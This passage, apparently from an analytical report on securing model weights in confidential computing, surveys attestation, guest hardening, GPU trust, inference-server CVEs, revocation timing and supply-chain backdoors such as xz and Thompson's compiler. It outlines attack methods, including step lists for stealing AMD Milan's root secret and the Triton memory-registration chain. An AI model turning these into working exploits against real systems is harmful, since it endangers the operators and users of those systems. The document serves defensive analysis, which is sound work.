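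The tables could be measured too, but Takekoshi and colleagues ask in their slides who would audit tables that come from an untrusted cloud, and how. In *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Linux Guest Kernel Security Specification*, Kleen and Reshetova describe a design in which the virtual firmware measures the tables into a TDX register. An injected table would change the register, so a verifier that checks it could refuse the VM. But Kleen and Reshetova don't expect a verifier to understand which AML might open a security hole in the kernel, and they warn that even a harmless-looking table could trigger an unknown bug in the interpreter. If an owner approves the provider's tables without being able to judge them, a matching measurement shows only that the VM received the approved tables, not that they are safe.

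Another remedy is to disable ACPI altogether, but that breaks compatibility with existing systems. Disabling only the channel that delivers the tables makes VMs harder to configure. Takekoshi and colleagues instead built a sandbox that restricts AML to unencrypted memory, which the guest uses to exchange data with devices. The Linux version took 396 lines of C. In tests on 18 confidential VM configurations from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, the sandbox stopped the attack and legitimate AML kept working. Each memory access by AML became 14.7% slower on Linux and 75.8% slower on Windows, but this hardly matters because most of these accesses happen at boot.

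An owner can't assume that vendors have applied such a fix. The attack was public by late 2024, but in March 2026 an advisory, which Positive Technologies lists as *PT-2026-29914* (2026), still warned users of Contrast, a product for running confidential containers. The advisory rates the flaw 8.4 out of 10 and notes that Contrast's threat model assumes an attacker who controls the host.

### Hardening the guest against its host

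Intel engineers have systematically tried to protect Linux guests from hostile input. *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Guest Linux Kernel Hardening Strategy*, by Reshetova, Lengyel and colleagues, describes disabling code the guest doesn't need, then reading and fuzzing what remains.

Disabling code comes first because the kernel has so much of it. Kleen and Reshetova found that device drivers account for more than 95% of the kernel's uses of the interfaces the host controls. Intel's reference kernel therefore blocks every driver for the PCI and ACPI buses that is not on a short list. The default list has four drivers for virtual devices, for the network, console, disk and file sharing. The engineers also disabled support for several other hypervisors, because a host could pretend to be one of them to get the guest to run unhardened code.

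A Linux driver typically has one function that runs when the kernel loads it and another that runs when the kernel finds a matching device, and the filter stops only the second. In version 5.15 of the kernel, Kleen and Reshetova counted 198 loading functions, which could take input from the host at 5,198 places in the code. According to slides by Intel (2022), 772 of those places read the configuration data of PCI devices, 91 read special processor registers, and the rest read device memory or numbered ports. The engineers therefore restricted these channels directly. For example, the guest accepts input only from a small list of ports, and it shares a region of device memory with the host only when a driver explicitly requests it.

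Even after all this, Reshetova and colleagues were left with well over 1,500 places where the guest's kernel could take input from the host. They found these places with Smatch, a program that analyzes source code without running it. They extended it to mark any value that might come from the host and follow it through the kernel. Engineers then examined the reported places by hand and classified them, for example as "safe" or a "concern". A typical concern was a number from the host that the kernel used as a position in memory. Every concern required patching or removing the code.

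Fuzzing served as a check on the code review. One fuzzer replaced the host's answers with generated values and recorded which code they reached. Another took snapshots of a running VM when its kernel read memory shared with devices, and repeatedly changed the contents of that memory. The second was needed because Smatch misses most of these reads, which look like any other memory access.

This work is careful and goes beyond what most software gets, but its limits are well documented. Reshetova and colleagues write that the approach does not guarantee complete security. They left out code specific to other makers' processors, so an owner on AMD hardware benefits less. The sample audit they published, for version 6.0-rc2, omits the "safe" and "concern" labels, which makes the judgments hard for outsiders to check. The reference kernel accepts only six of more than 55 kinds of ACPI table, but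 one of the six, DSDT, can contain a great deal of AML. Kleen and Reshetova list hardening the AML interpreter as future work, and BadAML has since shown that the interpreter matters for security.

Some of the protections are settings, which an owner can check by attestation. A single option on the kernel's command line, `tdx_disable_filter`, turns off the driver filter and re-enables much of the unhardened code. Kleen and Reshetova advise verifiers to always confirm that this option is not used. The virtual firmware measures the command line, so a match with a carefully chosen reference value confirms this. However, the check helps only if the kernel contains the filter, and an owner can't assume that a distribution's kernel has everything in Intel's reference version.

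The GPU is the biggest limitation for the model owner, because Intel's default list includes no GPU driver and the owner has to add one. Kleen and Reshetova write that anyone who enables another driver must harden it against the host in the same way, by auditing and fuzzing it. The owner's VM therefore contains one very large driver that was not in the configuration Intel's engineers studied, and a hostile host can tamper with that driver's communication with the GPU.

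### The GPU, its driver and its firmware

NVIDIA's driver runs inside the confidential VM. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the company's white paper, describes how the driver and the GPU's firmware agree on a shared secret key at startup and from then on encrypt what they send each other. On most current systems, the encrypted data passes through "bounce buffers", areas of ordinary memory that the host can read. The driver therefore holds the keys that protect the weights on their way to the GPU, and an attacker who can read the guest kernel's memory can get those keys.

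Gu and colleagues worked out how the GPU's own evidence is produced and checked on the H100, a GPU of the Hopper generation:

1. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU at the factory. The GPU combines its secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs reports.
2. The verifier checks the certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks an NVIDIA server whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them.
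3. The GPU sends a signed report with 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the versions of the firmware and the driver.
4. The verifier uses those versions to fetch lists of expected values from another NVIDIA server, and compares them with the report.

The GPU's report gives the driver's version, but the GPU can't directly read the driver, which runs in the VM's private memory. The owner needs the guest's measurements to confirm the driver's exact bytes. An owner who checks only the GPU's report could accept genuine firmware working with a modified driver.

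NVIDIA makes the GPU, vouches for its keys, writes its firmware and supplies the reference values. It publishes the source code of its attestation tools, and Gu and colleagues confirm that the kernel-mode drivers are open too. Most of the rest is closed, including the firmware, the CUDA runtime and the user-mode driver. The owner therefore has to accept the firmware's expected hashes without checking the source code behind them, and can't hire anyone to read that code without NVIDIA's cooperation.

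In their white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a system as trustworthy if people can verify that its hardware and software are authentic. They write that the GPU "will always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware" because of its root of trust and signature checks. Even if that is true, NVIDIA can sign firmware that contains a mistake, and the GPU will run it.

Gu and colleagues, who work at IBM and Ohio State University, are among the few outsiders to have examined the system in detail. They put one H100 into a confidential VM on an AMD server and acted as a hostile host. First they tried to read the GPU's control registers, which have about 4.2 million fields. With confidential computing on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, so the GPU's firewall was clearly working. But 1,042 fields returned other values, and NVIDIA has not documented what most of its registers do.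 Gu and colleagues ask the company to explain why these fields need to stay accessible.

They then watched the data passing between the VM and the GPU. The driver sends commands to the GPU through a queue in shared memory. The commands were encrypted, but most of their metadata was not, including the pointers that mark how far each side has read and written. A host could see when the driver issued commands, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them by changing the pointers. On another path, the duration of a transfer revealed something about its size. In the channels that clear the GPU's memory after use, some signals that coordinate the work were unprotected.

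These leaks expose control information, and Gu and colleagues don't describe recovering a model's weights through them. But the leaks show that you can't learn everything the host can see from the white paper. Because the software is closed, Gu and colleagues had to mark both confidentiality and integrity as unknown for the path that ordinary CUDA programs use, which matters most to an inference server. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. Newer hardware may behave differently. With a suitable processor, Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the link directly, without bounce buffers. They also encrypt the connections between GPUs, which Hopper leaves unencrypted.

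The driver also has ordinary bugs, and NVIDIA publishes bulletins about them several times a year. The October 2025 bulletin included CVE-2025-23280, a flaw that lets an attacker make the Linux driver use memory it has already freed. The security company Quarkslab found this flaw and a related one in the open kernel modules, and showed that an unprivileged program could use them to read and write the kernel's memory. The January 2026 bulletin listed CVE-2025-33219, an integer overflow in the Linux kernel module. An attacker needs to be running code inside the VM to use flaws like these, so they mainly threaten owners who rely on the kernel to separate programs from each other. Quarkslab could find its two flaws by reading code that NVIDIA had published, but nobody outside the company can read the firmware's code.

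Gu and colleagues also note that the VM can fully configure the GPU, so compromising the VM undermines the GPU's protections too. An attacker can attack the weakest component of the combined system, and the GPU's evidence will still be genuine.

### Flaws in inference servers

The inference server is the easiest component for strangers to reach, because it processes whatever they send. It also holds the weights. Several flaws from 2025 and 2026 would have been serious for the model owner.

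In August 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a chain of three flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's inference server. An attacker could send an oversized request and get back an error message containing the name of an internal memory area. Triton also had a public feature that let clients register shared memory for faster transfers, but it didn't check whether the name a client gave belonged to an internal area. The attacker could therefore register the internal area, read and change its contents, and then run code on the server without logging in. Wiz listed model theft among the consequences. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in version 25.07.

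vLLM, a popular open-source inference server, had a different kind of problem (CVE-2025-62164). It allowed clients to send a prompt already converted into numbers, in a file format of the PyTorch library. vLLM loaded the file without checking it properly, and a malformed one could make the server write outside the memory it had set aside. This could crash the server and might let the attacker run code. A change in PyTorch, which had stopped performing certain checks by default, contributed to the flaw. A reviewer who read only vLLM's code, or only PyTorch's, could easily have missed it.

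Another vLLM flaw, CVE-2026-22778, also depended on a library. An error message for an invalid image revealed a memory address, which made it much easier to exploit a bug in a video decoder that vLLM used. An owner whose model handles only text might never need the decoder but could still be running a server that includes it.

Like other takeovers after launch, these attacks would have left the measurements unchanged. Confidential computing doesn't make such flaws more likely, and it still prevents the host from copying the VM's memory directly. But the host can try to exploit a flaw by sending the VM a request.

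### Smaller stacks and their costs

The owner can try to reduce the amount of code they have to trust, and some of it is easy to remove. *UEFI virtual machine firmware hardening through snapshots and attack surface reduction* (2021) describes removing the graphical interface, network protocols and the ability to start from a USB stick from OVMF, the open-source firmware for virtual machines. A server in a data center is unlikely to need these features.

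An owner can strip Linux in a similar way, by building a kernel with only the drivers and features that one VM needs. If drivers are 70% of the code, leaving out nearly all of them removes some 28 million lines. Around 12 million remain, although much of that code is for other types of processor or for features the owner can switch off. A driver that isn't in the image can't run, whatever device the host presents. But the owner has to build the kernel, test it, and produce new reference values after every update, which a distribution would otherwise do for thousands of customers at once. An owner who falls behind with updates could be less safe than with a larger kernel that somebody else keeps current.

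A more radical option is to replace Linux. Peng and colleagues built Asterinas, a kernel of just over 100,000 lines in Rust, a language whose compiler rules out most memory errors. Rust lets programmers suspend those checks in sections marked "unsafe", which a kernel needs to control hardware. Asterinas allows such sections only in a central framework, so all other code, including the drivers, has to pass the compiler's checks. The framework makes up about 14% of the code, so a reviewer looking for memory errors can concentrate on roughly 14,000 lines.

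In tests by Peng and colleagues, Asterinas ran the web server Nginx at 1.17 times the speed of Linux, the database Redis at 1.31 times, and the database SQLite at 0.85 times. It supports over 210 of Linux's more than 300 system calls (the requests that programs make to the kernel), so some programs will not run without changes.

The 14% figure covers only the code that must be trusted for memory safety, but the owner also needs the weights to stay confidential. Peng and colleagues cite an estimate that memory errors cause 60 to 70% of the vulnerabilities in system software written in C, so a substantial share have other causes. A file system in safe Rust can still write a secret to the wrong file, and a network driver can still send data to the wrong address. Much of the other 86% of Asterinas is therefore still in the TCB for confidentiality, as are the compiler that builds it and the firmware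 that loads it.

Gramine-TDX, presented in 2024, is a small kernel built for confidential VMs. It runs unmodified Linux programs on Intel TDX, with far less code than Linux and fewer points of contact with the host. Programs that mostly compute run at close to normal speed, but those that use the network or files heavily can slow down considerably, so it suits a service that handles keys or signs documents better than one that moves a lot of data.

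Neither kernel is a ready replacement for Linux, because NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver uses functions inside the Linux kernel, while these kernels reproduce only the interface that Linux offers to programs. The driver's source is open, so somebody could port it, but they would also have to keep up with NVIDIA's releases and persuade the model owner that the port was as sound as the original. Even then, the owner would have a small kernel alongside a large driver, the same closed CUDA libraries, and the same closed GPU firmware.

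## Approved versions that contain vulnerabilities

The model owner approves a version based on what people know about it that day, and its entry on the list stays valid until somebody removes it. But a flaw is usually in the code from the start, and people find it later, sometimes much later. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes an extreme case. An approval can therefore be reasonable on the day the owner makes it and still admit exploitable code from that day on.

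### A timeline with invented dates

Suppose the following happens to one version of the GPU driver.

| Date | Event | Days since approval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | A programmer introduces the flaw | −91 |
| 2 June 2025 | The owner approves the version that contains it | 0 |
| 12 January 2026 | An attacker finds the flaw and keeps it secret | 224 |
| 16 March 2026 | A researcher discloses the flaw | 287 |
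| 30 March 2026 | The maker releases a patched version, and the owner adds it to the list | 301 |
| 27 April 2026 | The owner withdraws the old reference value | 329 |

The verifier reports a match for exploitable code for 329 days, and the flaw is public for the last 42 of them. A patched version becomes available 14 days after the flaw is made public, but the owner continues to accept the old version for another 28 days.

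Even an owner who withdrew the old version on the day of disclosure would have accepted exploitable code for 287 days, or 87% of the total. For the first 224 of those days, nobody knows about the flaw, so it does no harm. For the next 63 days, the attacker knows about it, but the owner can't because no public report exists for a verifier to consult. In all, the attacker has 105 days to use the flaw against a VM that passes attestation.

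The owner could make approvals expire unless somebody checks the version against current vulnerability reports. A 90-day limit would make no difference here, because the checks on days 90, 180 and 270 come before the flaw is reported, and the next is due on day 360, after the owner has already withdrawn the version. With a 30-day limit, the check on day 300 would find the flaw and cut the exposure after disclosure from 42 days to 13. Expiry dates are mostly useful against forgetting, which is probably a bigger problem in practice than the table suggests.

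Withdrawing a reference value prevents only future key releases. A VM that received the key in February still has it in May, and still has the old driver loaded, unless somebody has shut the VM down.

### Why the oldest accepted version matters most

Suppose the owner moves all its own VMs to the patched driver on 31 March. The service is still vulnerable, even though the problem looks solved to the staff who run it, because the old driver's reference value is still on the list and the host decides which disk image to start. A hostile host can start an old image, let it pass attestation, wait for the owner to release the key, and then exploit the flaw. It can do this until 27 April, almost four weeks after the owner's move. It needs to succeed only once, because every VM receives the same key.

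Suppose the owner's list of approved drivers contains versions 1 to 4, where version 2 fixes flaw A, version 3 fixes flaw B and version 4 fixes flaw C. The host can then start version 1 and exploit any of the three flaws. Adding version 5 to the list doesn't prevent this. Removing version 1 eliminates only flaw A, and the owner has to remove versions 1 to 3 to eliminate flaw C.

The host will choose the weakest accepted version. For publicly known flaws, that is usually the oldest version, because it lacks every later fix and attackers can study those fixes to work out what they repaired. But a new version can also introduce a serious flaw of its own.

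An owner who checks each component against a separate list gives the host even more choice. If the owner approves four versions each of the kernel, driver and inference server, the host can run any of 64 combinations, including the oldest version of all three. The owner has probably tested only a few of these. Approving the hash of a whole disk image prevents the host from mixing versions, but the owner then needs a new reference value whenever any component changes.

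### BlackLotus and the Windows boot loaders

Criminals have exploited flawed boot loaders that ordinary Windows computers still accepted after a patch was released. Under Secure Boot, the firmware starts a boot loader only if it has a valid signature from an accepted party, such as Microsoft, and is not on a list of forbidden boot loaders. In January 2022 Microsoft patched CVE-2022-21894, a flaw in its boot loader that let an attacker bypass Secure Boot. Microsoft did not add the flawed boot loaders to the forbidden list, so computers continued to accept them.

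By late 2022 criminals were selling BlackLotus, malware that loads before the operating system, for about $5,000. It included a copy of an old Microsoft boot loader. An attacker with administrator rights on a fully updated Windows 11 computer could install that copy, restart the computer, and use the flaw to run code before Windows started. The malware could then turn off Windows' defences. This worked because the patch for the flaw had replaced the computer's boot loader without changing which boot loaders the computer would accept. The security company ESET published an analysis in March 2023, about fourteen months after the patch.

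Microsoft had reasons to revoke the flawed boot loaders slowly. A computer refuses any boot loader on its forbidden list, including copies on installation discs, recovery drives and old backups. A computer that received the new list before the new boot loader would not start, and sending it a correction would be hard. There were also many flawed boot loaders to list, and the motherboard memory that holds the list is small. In May 2023 Microsoft released revocations along with the patch for a related flaw, but left them off by default and planned to enforce them in later stages. That June, the NSA warned administrators that patching alone did not remove the threat.

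The model owner can block a vulnerable version more easily than Microsoft could, because the owner only has to delete one line on its own verifier, while Microsoft had to change a list on each of a huge number of computers. That advantage shrinks if the owner accepts any driver with a valid signature from the maker, instead of particular hashes. Such a rule accepts every old version the maker ever signed, so the owner has to keep a list of exceptions.

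### What AMD's EPYC Milan chips could prove

The host can also load old firmware onto AMD's secure processor, because it can rewrite the flash memory that stores the firmware. AMD knew about this problem. In its earlier designs, each chip signed reports with one fixed key, so a host could load old firmware, exploit a flaw to steal the key, and then sign reports that named any firmware version.

With SEV-SNP, AMD made the signing key depend on the firmware version. As *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* explains, the chip starts from a root secret and hashes it again and again to get a secret for each version:

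```
s(255) = root secret
s(v - 1) = H(s(v))
```

Firmware of version *v* signs with a key that the chip derives from that version's secret, s(*v*). Version 8 can hash its secret three times to get version 5's secret, but version 5 can't get version 8's secret without reversing the hash function. (The real scheme repeats this for three layers of firmware and microcode.) A valid signature with the version 8 key therefore proves that the firmware is version 8 or later, as long as nobody has the root secret. This lets an owner who requires at least version 8 check the requirement without trusting the host.

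On EPYC Milan, the first generation of chips with SEV-SNP, the paper's attack defeats this design with software alone. The attack starts from CVE-2021-26315, a flaw AMD disclosed in 2021. The flaw is in code built permanently into the chip, so AMD could not replace the code. Instead, AMD relied on newer firmware and the version-specific keys to let customers tell a safe machine from an unsafe one.

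1. The host puts old firmware in the flash memory and uses the 2021 flaw to run its own code on the secure processor.
2. That code goes after the fuses, tiny one-time switches in the chip that store the root secret. AMD had blocked reading the sensitive fuses, but had not properly blocked writing to them.
3. The attacker can then burn a public key of their own into the chip, which makes it accept malicious firmware with a high version number. Alternatively, they can alter the fuses and work out the secret bit by bit from the effects. Either method yields the root secret.
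4. With the root secret, the attacker computes the signing key for any version and forges reports.

A minimum version in the owner's policy doesn't stop an attacker from running older, vulnerable firmware on the chip. Even if the owner has refused that firmware for years, running it once is enough to steal the secret that all later proofs depend on. The attacker can then forge reports with any launch measurement, so the verifier can no longer assume that the signing keys are sound. The oldest version the hardware will load can therefore matter as much as the oldest version the verifier accepts.

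The two researchers reported the first half of the attack to AMD in January 2026 and the second half in April. AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action, since the attack depends on a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. I don't find this convincing, because version-specific keys exist to protect customers after someone finds a flaw in old firmware. The researchers suggest including the accepted public key when deriving the secret, and giving future chips proper write protection for the fuses. Meanwhile, a model owner with valuable weights can refuse all Milan chips, since AMD certifies each generation under a separate root key.

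### The Linux TCP flaw of October 2026

Sometimes an owner has no fixed version to require. CVE-2026-98432, a flaw in the code that sets up TCP connections over IPv4, had been in Linux since version 4.4, released in 2016. When a server accepts a connection, the kernel passes some optional data from the request to the new connection without copying it. If the client repeats its request at the right moment, one processor can free the data while another is still reading it. An attacker can trigger this without a password through a port that accepts connections.

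The Linux kernel's developers released a fix for a server flaw on 11 October, according to Heaton's *Linux fixed this server flaw on 11 October. Check your distribution has* (2026). On 27 October, Anthropic announced in *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) that an unreleased model had written a working exploit for it. The exploit gave a remote attacker full control of servers that accept multipath TCP, a feature that lets one connection use several network paths.

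Two days later, The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score* (2026) reported that Ubuntu and Red Hat Enterprise Linux still had no fixed kernel. Debian, SUSE, Oracle and Amazon had shipped fixes for at least some of their kernels. Red Hat released a fix on 1 November, 21 days after the original fix, according to The Hacker News' *Red Hat Patches 9.8-Rated Linux TCP RCE Flaw* (2026). Ubuntu's fix for its main long-term releases was in an optional testing channel by 2 November. By 10 November, Ubuntu's status page *CVE-2026-98432* listed those releases as fixed and three older ones as still vulnerable.

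An owner who uses Ubuntu 24.04, one of the systems NVIDIA lists for its GPUs, might accept only the newest kernel in the regular channel. On 29 October, even this strict policy would have produced a match for a kernel with a flaw that the Linux CVE team scored 9.8 out of 10. Moving to another distribution or building a kernel from the corrected source would have helped, but few owners could do either in two days.

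Such a VM was open to the known exploit only if a program on it enabled multipath TCP. Programs written in recent versions of Go enable it by default when they listen for connections, so a small monitoring tool could expose a VM even if its inference server never uses the feature. Ubuntu's security team also pointed out that the flaw is not specific to multipath TCP.

Severity scores also need care here. Red Hat first scored the flaw 5.9, which Heaton attributes to the difficulty of getting the timing right, and later raised the score to 9.8. A confidential VM's host carries its network traffic and decides when each of its virtual processors runs. Researchers have used this kind of control to step through a VM's execution a little at a time. I expect a hostile host would find the timing much easier than a stranger on the internet would, but this is an inference that no one has demonstrated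 for this flaw.

Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-016 Use-after-free* and the Ubuntu page both offered a temporary firewall rule that drops the packets known to trigger the flaw. Ubuntu warned that the rule reduces the risk but does not fully prevent exploitation. A confidential VM also has to measure the rule, or the host may be able to remove it unnoticed.

### Reporting code as recognized but flawed

On 29 October a verifier could have identified a kernel both as Ubuntu's and as vulnerable. A yes-or-no answer cannot convey both facts. Under the draft standard by Voit and colleagues, the verifier instead sends a number in one of four tiers for each aspect of a machine, including the executables the machine has loaded.

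| Tier | Standard values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 0, 1 | The verifier asserts nothing, because it malfunctioned, had too little evidence or met something it couldn't evaluate |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | The verifier supports this aspect of the machine's trustworthiness |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | The verifier warns about this aspect |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | The verifier considers the machine explicitly untrustworthy in this respect |

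Ubuntu's kernel fits the executables value of 32 described earlier, which means genuine code with known flaws. The draft mentions a simple policy of accepting a machine only if all its recent values are affirming. Under that policy, the owner would withhold the key. An owner could instead respond to a 32 by withholding the weights but still letting the VM handle public data.

A 32 doesn't identify the flaw, which could be the TCP flaw or a bug in an unused Bluetooth driver. If a verifier took "known bugs" literally, Linux would almost never get a 2, since at the recent rate even a filtered list of kernel CVEs gains two or three entries a day. Someone therefore has to decide which flaws count. Two honest verifiers with different policies could give the same VM a 2 and a 32, so the owner needs to know which policy the verifier used.

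The result can also go out of date. In what the draft calls the passport model, the VM collects a signed result from the verifier and shows it to the relying party later. If the verifier signs a 2 in the morning and a researcher discloses a flaw at noon, the signature is still valid in the evening. The draft therefore lists freshness among the things a relying party needs to know, and gives a way to calculate a result's age. In the invented timeline, an owner who accepted week-old results could release the key to the old driver for up to a week after withdrawing its approval, so the 42 days after disclosure would become 49.

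### The costs of withdrawing and patching quickly

Withdrawing a version as soon as somebody discloses a serious flaw can cause an outage. In the timeline, that would mean withdrawing it on 16 March, two weeks before the patched driver exists. VMs that already have the key would keep working, but the owner's key server would refuse any VM that restarts and any new VM that the owner starts to meet demand. After a power failure, the whole service could be down until 30 March.

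As a rough rule, withdrawing approval of a vulnerable version at once makes sense if the daily chance that somebody uses the flaw to steal the weights, multiplied by the loss if they do, is greater than the daily cost of the resulting outage. If the weights are worth $200 million and an outage costs $40,000 a day, the break-even chance is 1 in 5,000 per day. For weights worth $1 million, it is 1 in 25. Nobody can estimate the chance of theft well, but an owner with very valuable weights should probably accept the outage once a working exploit exists, even if the exploit isn't public.

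Distributions face a similar choice on a larger scale. Ubuntu's *Fixes available in -proposed pocket for CVE-2026-98432* attributed the wait for a Linux TCP fix to testing by Canonical, Ubuntu's maker, which tests kernels on more than 2,000 certified servers and devices before general release. Sneddon (2026), in *Ubuntu users slam Canonical over late Linux TCP bug fix*, reported that many users were furious. The fix was reportedly two lines long, and Debian had shipped it weeks earlier. The delay seems to have come from a fixed testing period in Canonical's new release schedule, although Canonical had introduced that schedule to deliver fixes faster.

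The users have a point, but so does Canonical, because a faulty kernel update could stop many working servers at once. A model owner has one VM image and perhaps two types of server, so it doesn't need to wait for tests on 2,000 kinds of machine. Canonical offered the early kernel to users who run their own tests, and an owner who can test an image in a day should do so. The owner should also set the date for withdrawing the old version when adding the new one. Cutting the overlap from four weeks to one reduces the exposure after disclosure in the timeline from 42 days to 21.

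A patched version is also new code, and any examination the owner relied on was of the old version. With open source, a reviewer can read just the differences, which is manageable for a two-line fix but harder when a distribution bundles the fix with other changes. With NVIDIA's closed firmware, the owner can't read the differences.

Patches can also be incomplete. In their description of the TCP fix, the developers mention a similar problem in an IPv6 code path that only one specialized feature uses, and they leave it for a separate patch. An owner who approved the fixed kernel immediately would have been right, because the remaining problem was much narrower, but would still have approved a kernel with a known flaw.

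Updating is usually worthwhile because it removes a flaw that attackers know how to use, and they have yet to find any flaws it adds. But an owner who approves updates within hours has little time to read them, and so relies on whoever prepared the update to have made only the changes they described.

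## Backdoors in code that measures correctly

Most of the flaws described so far were mistakes, but a backdoor is placed deliberately to defeat a program's apparent security. The hash covers the backdoor like any other part of the program, so a VM that loads the program produces a true match.

Whoever plants a backdoor knows about it from the start. In the invented timeline, the driver's flaw did no harm for the first 224 days after approval because nobody knew about it. If the programmer had put it there on purpose, an attacker could have used it on the first day.

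A backdoor's author can also design it to survive inspection. Programmers tend to repeat the same mistakes, and many tools search for them. The author can run these tools before releasing the code and rewrite the backdoor until they report nothing. Or the author can make the backdoor look like a common mistake, so that a reviewer who finds it will probably report it as a bug, and the author can thank them and fix it.

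Cruder backdoors can survive because outsiders can't read the code. Around 1994 a developer at the software company Borland built an account with a fixed password into its InterBase database, and versions released through 2001 contained it. Outside developers found it less than six months after the source code became public in July 2000.

The code's author may even supply the reference value, and attestation schemes usually trust whoever supplies it. Imamura instead treats the developer as the adversary, who may present forged or outdated reference values and code. With closed software such as NVIDIA's GPU firmware, the owner has no other source of reference values.

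### Three places for a backdoor

An attacker can put a backdoor in the source code, in the tools and machines that turn it into a release, or in a special version that only selected users receive. The table compares three checks. The signature in the table is the software maker's on its release, not the processor's on the attestation report. In a reproducible rebuild, someone else compiles the published source and compares the result with the release byte for byte.

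| Place | Does the measurement match? | Is the maker's signature valid? | What does a reproducible rebuild give? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Yes | Yes | The same file, including the backdoor |
| Build tools or release process | Yes, if the reference value comes from the affected build | Yes, if the maker signs the result | A different file, unless the rebuilder's tools or inputs have the same backdoor |
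| Special version for selected users | Yes, if the victim accepts the reference value that comes with it | Yes, if the maker cooperates or has lost control of its key | A different file, if the rebuilder starts from the source that everyone else gets |

A rebuild compares a release with its source, so it can't expose a backdoor that is in both. It is most useful against tampering between the two. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* collects examples. In 2015, attackers persuaded developers of iPhone apps to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's development software. It added malicious code to more than 4,000 apps, which their developers then submitted to Apple's store in good faith. Reading the apps' source code would not have exposed the malicious code, which was only in the compiled apps.

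A valid signature shows only that someone with the key signed the file. Wheeler quotes a warning from the developers of Qubes OS, a security-focused operating system, that properly signed code can still contain a backdoor. A developer might be malicious or coerced, or an attacker might have broken into the developer's laptop.

### Thompson's compiler

A compiler translates source code into the machine code that a computer runs. Thompson (1984) showed in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that a compiler can insert a backdoor that no longer appears in any source code.

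1. It is possible to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can also carry any amount of extra material, which it copies along with the rest.
2. A compiler can retain information that its source no longer contains. The C compiler is itself written in C. To teach it that the symbol `\v` means a vertical tab, a programmer first writes the tab's code number, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. The new compiler understands `\v`, so the programmer can now replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. The number is then only in the compiled program, which passes it on whenever it compiles a new version of itself.
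3. Thompson changed the compiler so that it recognized the source code of Unix's login program and made the compiled program accept an extra password. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this. He therefore added a second change, which recognized the source of the compiler itself and inserted both changes again. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source.

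From then on, the compiler's source was clean, but compiling it with the altered compiler produced another altered compiler. The login program's source was clean too, but the compiled program still had the extra password. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same attack could be made through an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode, and that it gets harder to detect at lower levels.

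An ordinary reproducible rebuild does not detect this backdoor. If ten people compile the login program with the same altered compiler, they get ten identical files, all with the backdoor. A model owner who rebuilt the inference server in this way would get the expected measurement and could wrongly conclude that the published source describes everything the server does.

According to Wheeler, Thompson really built such a compiler but never released it publicly. Because of a bug, it grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. Colleagues noticed and experimented with it until the copying mechanism broke, and Thompson isn't sure they ever realized what was going on.

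### Wheeler's second compiler

Wheeler's answer, based on an idea by Henry Spencer, is to check the first compiler with a second, independent one. Suppose A is the suspect compiler, which its makers built by having it compile its own source, and T is the independent one.

```
stage 1 = source of A, compiled with T
stage 2 = source of A, compiled with stage 1
compare stage 2 with A, byte for byte
```

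A and T translate programs differently, so stage 1 won't be identical to A. But stage 1 comes from A's source, so it should behave as that source specifies. When it compiles A's source, the result, stage 2, should be identical to what a clean A produces when it compiles itself. If A carries Thompson's changes, its file contains extra code that stage 2 lacks, and the two don't match.

The method assumes that T, and the computer and tools used for the check, contain no hidden changes that affect the result. T can be slow, or even malicious in other ways, as long as it compiles A's source correctly. A's source must also be available, and A must always produce the same output from the same input.

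The assumption is much weaker than trusting A outright. To escape detection, an attacker has to corrupt both A and every compiler used to check it. The defender can choose T after the attack, use several compilers in turn, or write a simple one. Thompson was therefore too pessimistic about compilers, although someone still has to trust the hardware that runs the check.

Wheeler tested the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one he had deliberately corrupted. Others have since applied it to GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a starting point for building a whole operating system from source. They used three Linux distributions with three versions of GCC and got identical results each time. Wheeler thinks this increases confidence only a little, because related compilers and systems could all have inherited the same hidden change.

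Passing the test shows that a compiler's executable corresponds to its source. Someone still has to read that source and the source of the program the owner wants to run. Attackers have also found easier methods than Thompson's, such as tampering with a project's releases.

### The xz Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools and a library, liblzma, that most Linux distributions include. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reported on 29 March that somebody had put a backdoor in the project's own releases. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the two affected versions, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, to late February and 9 March.

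Most of the backdoor's code was in the public repository, inside two compressed files that looked like test data. Nothing in the repository unpacked them. The line that started the unpacking was in a build script and appeared only in the release archives, the source packages the project published for distributions to build from. When a distribution built xz from an archive, the script extracted the hidden code and added it to liblzma.

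The script added the code only on 64-bit Linux for Intel and AMD processors, with the usual compiler, and only during a Debian or RPM package build. Freund thought the last condition was probably meant to frustrate investigators, since someone who compiled the library by hand would get a clean copy.

The target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma directly, but Debian and several other distributions had modified it in a way that loaded the library. The backdoor then took over a function that checks login keys. Because that function runs before a user has logged in, Freund expected the backdoor to allow unauthorized access or let an attacker run code.

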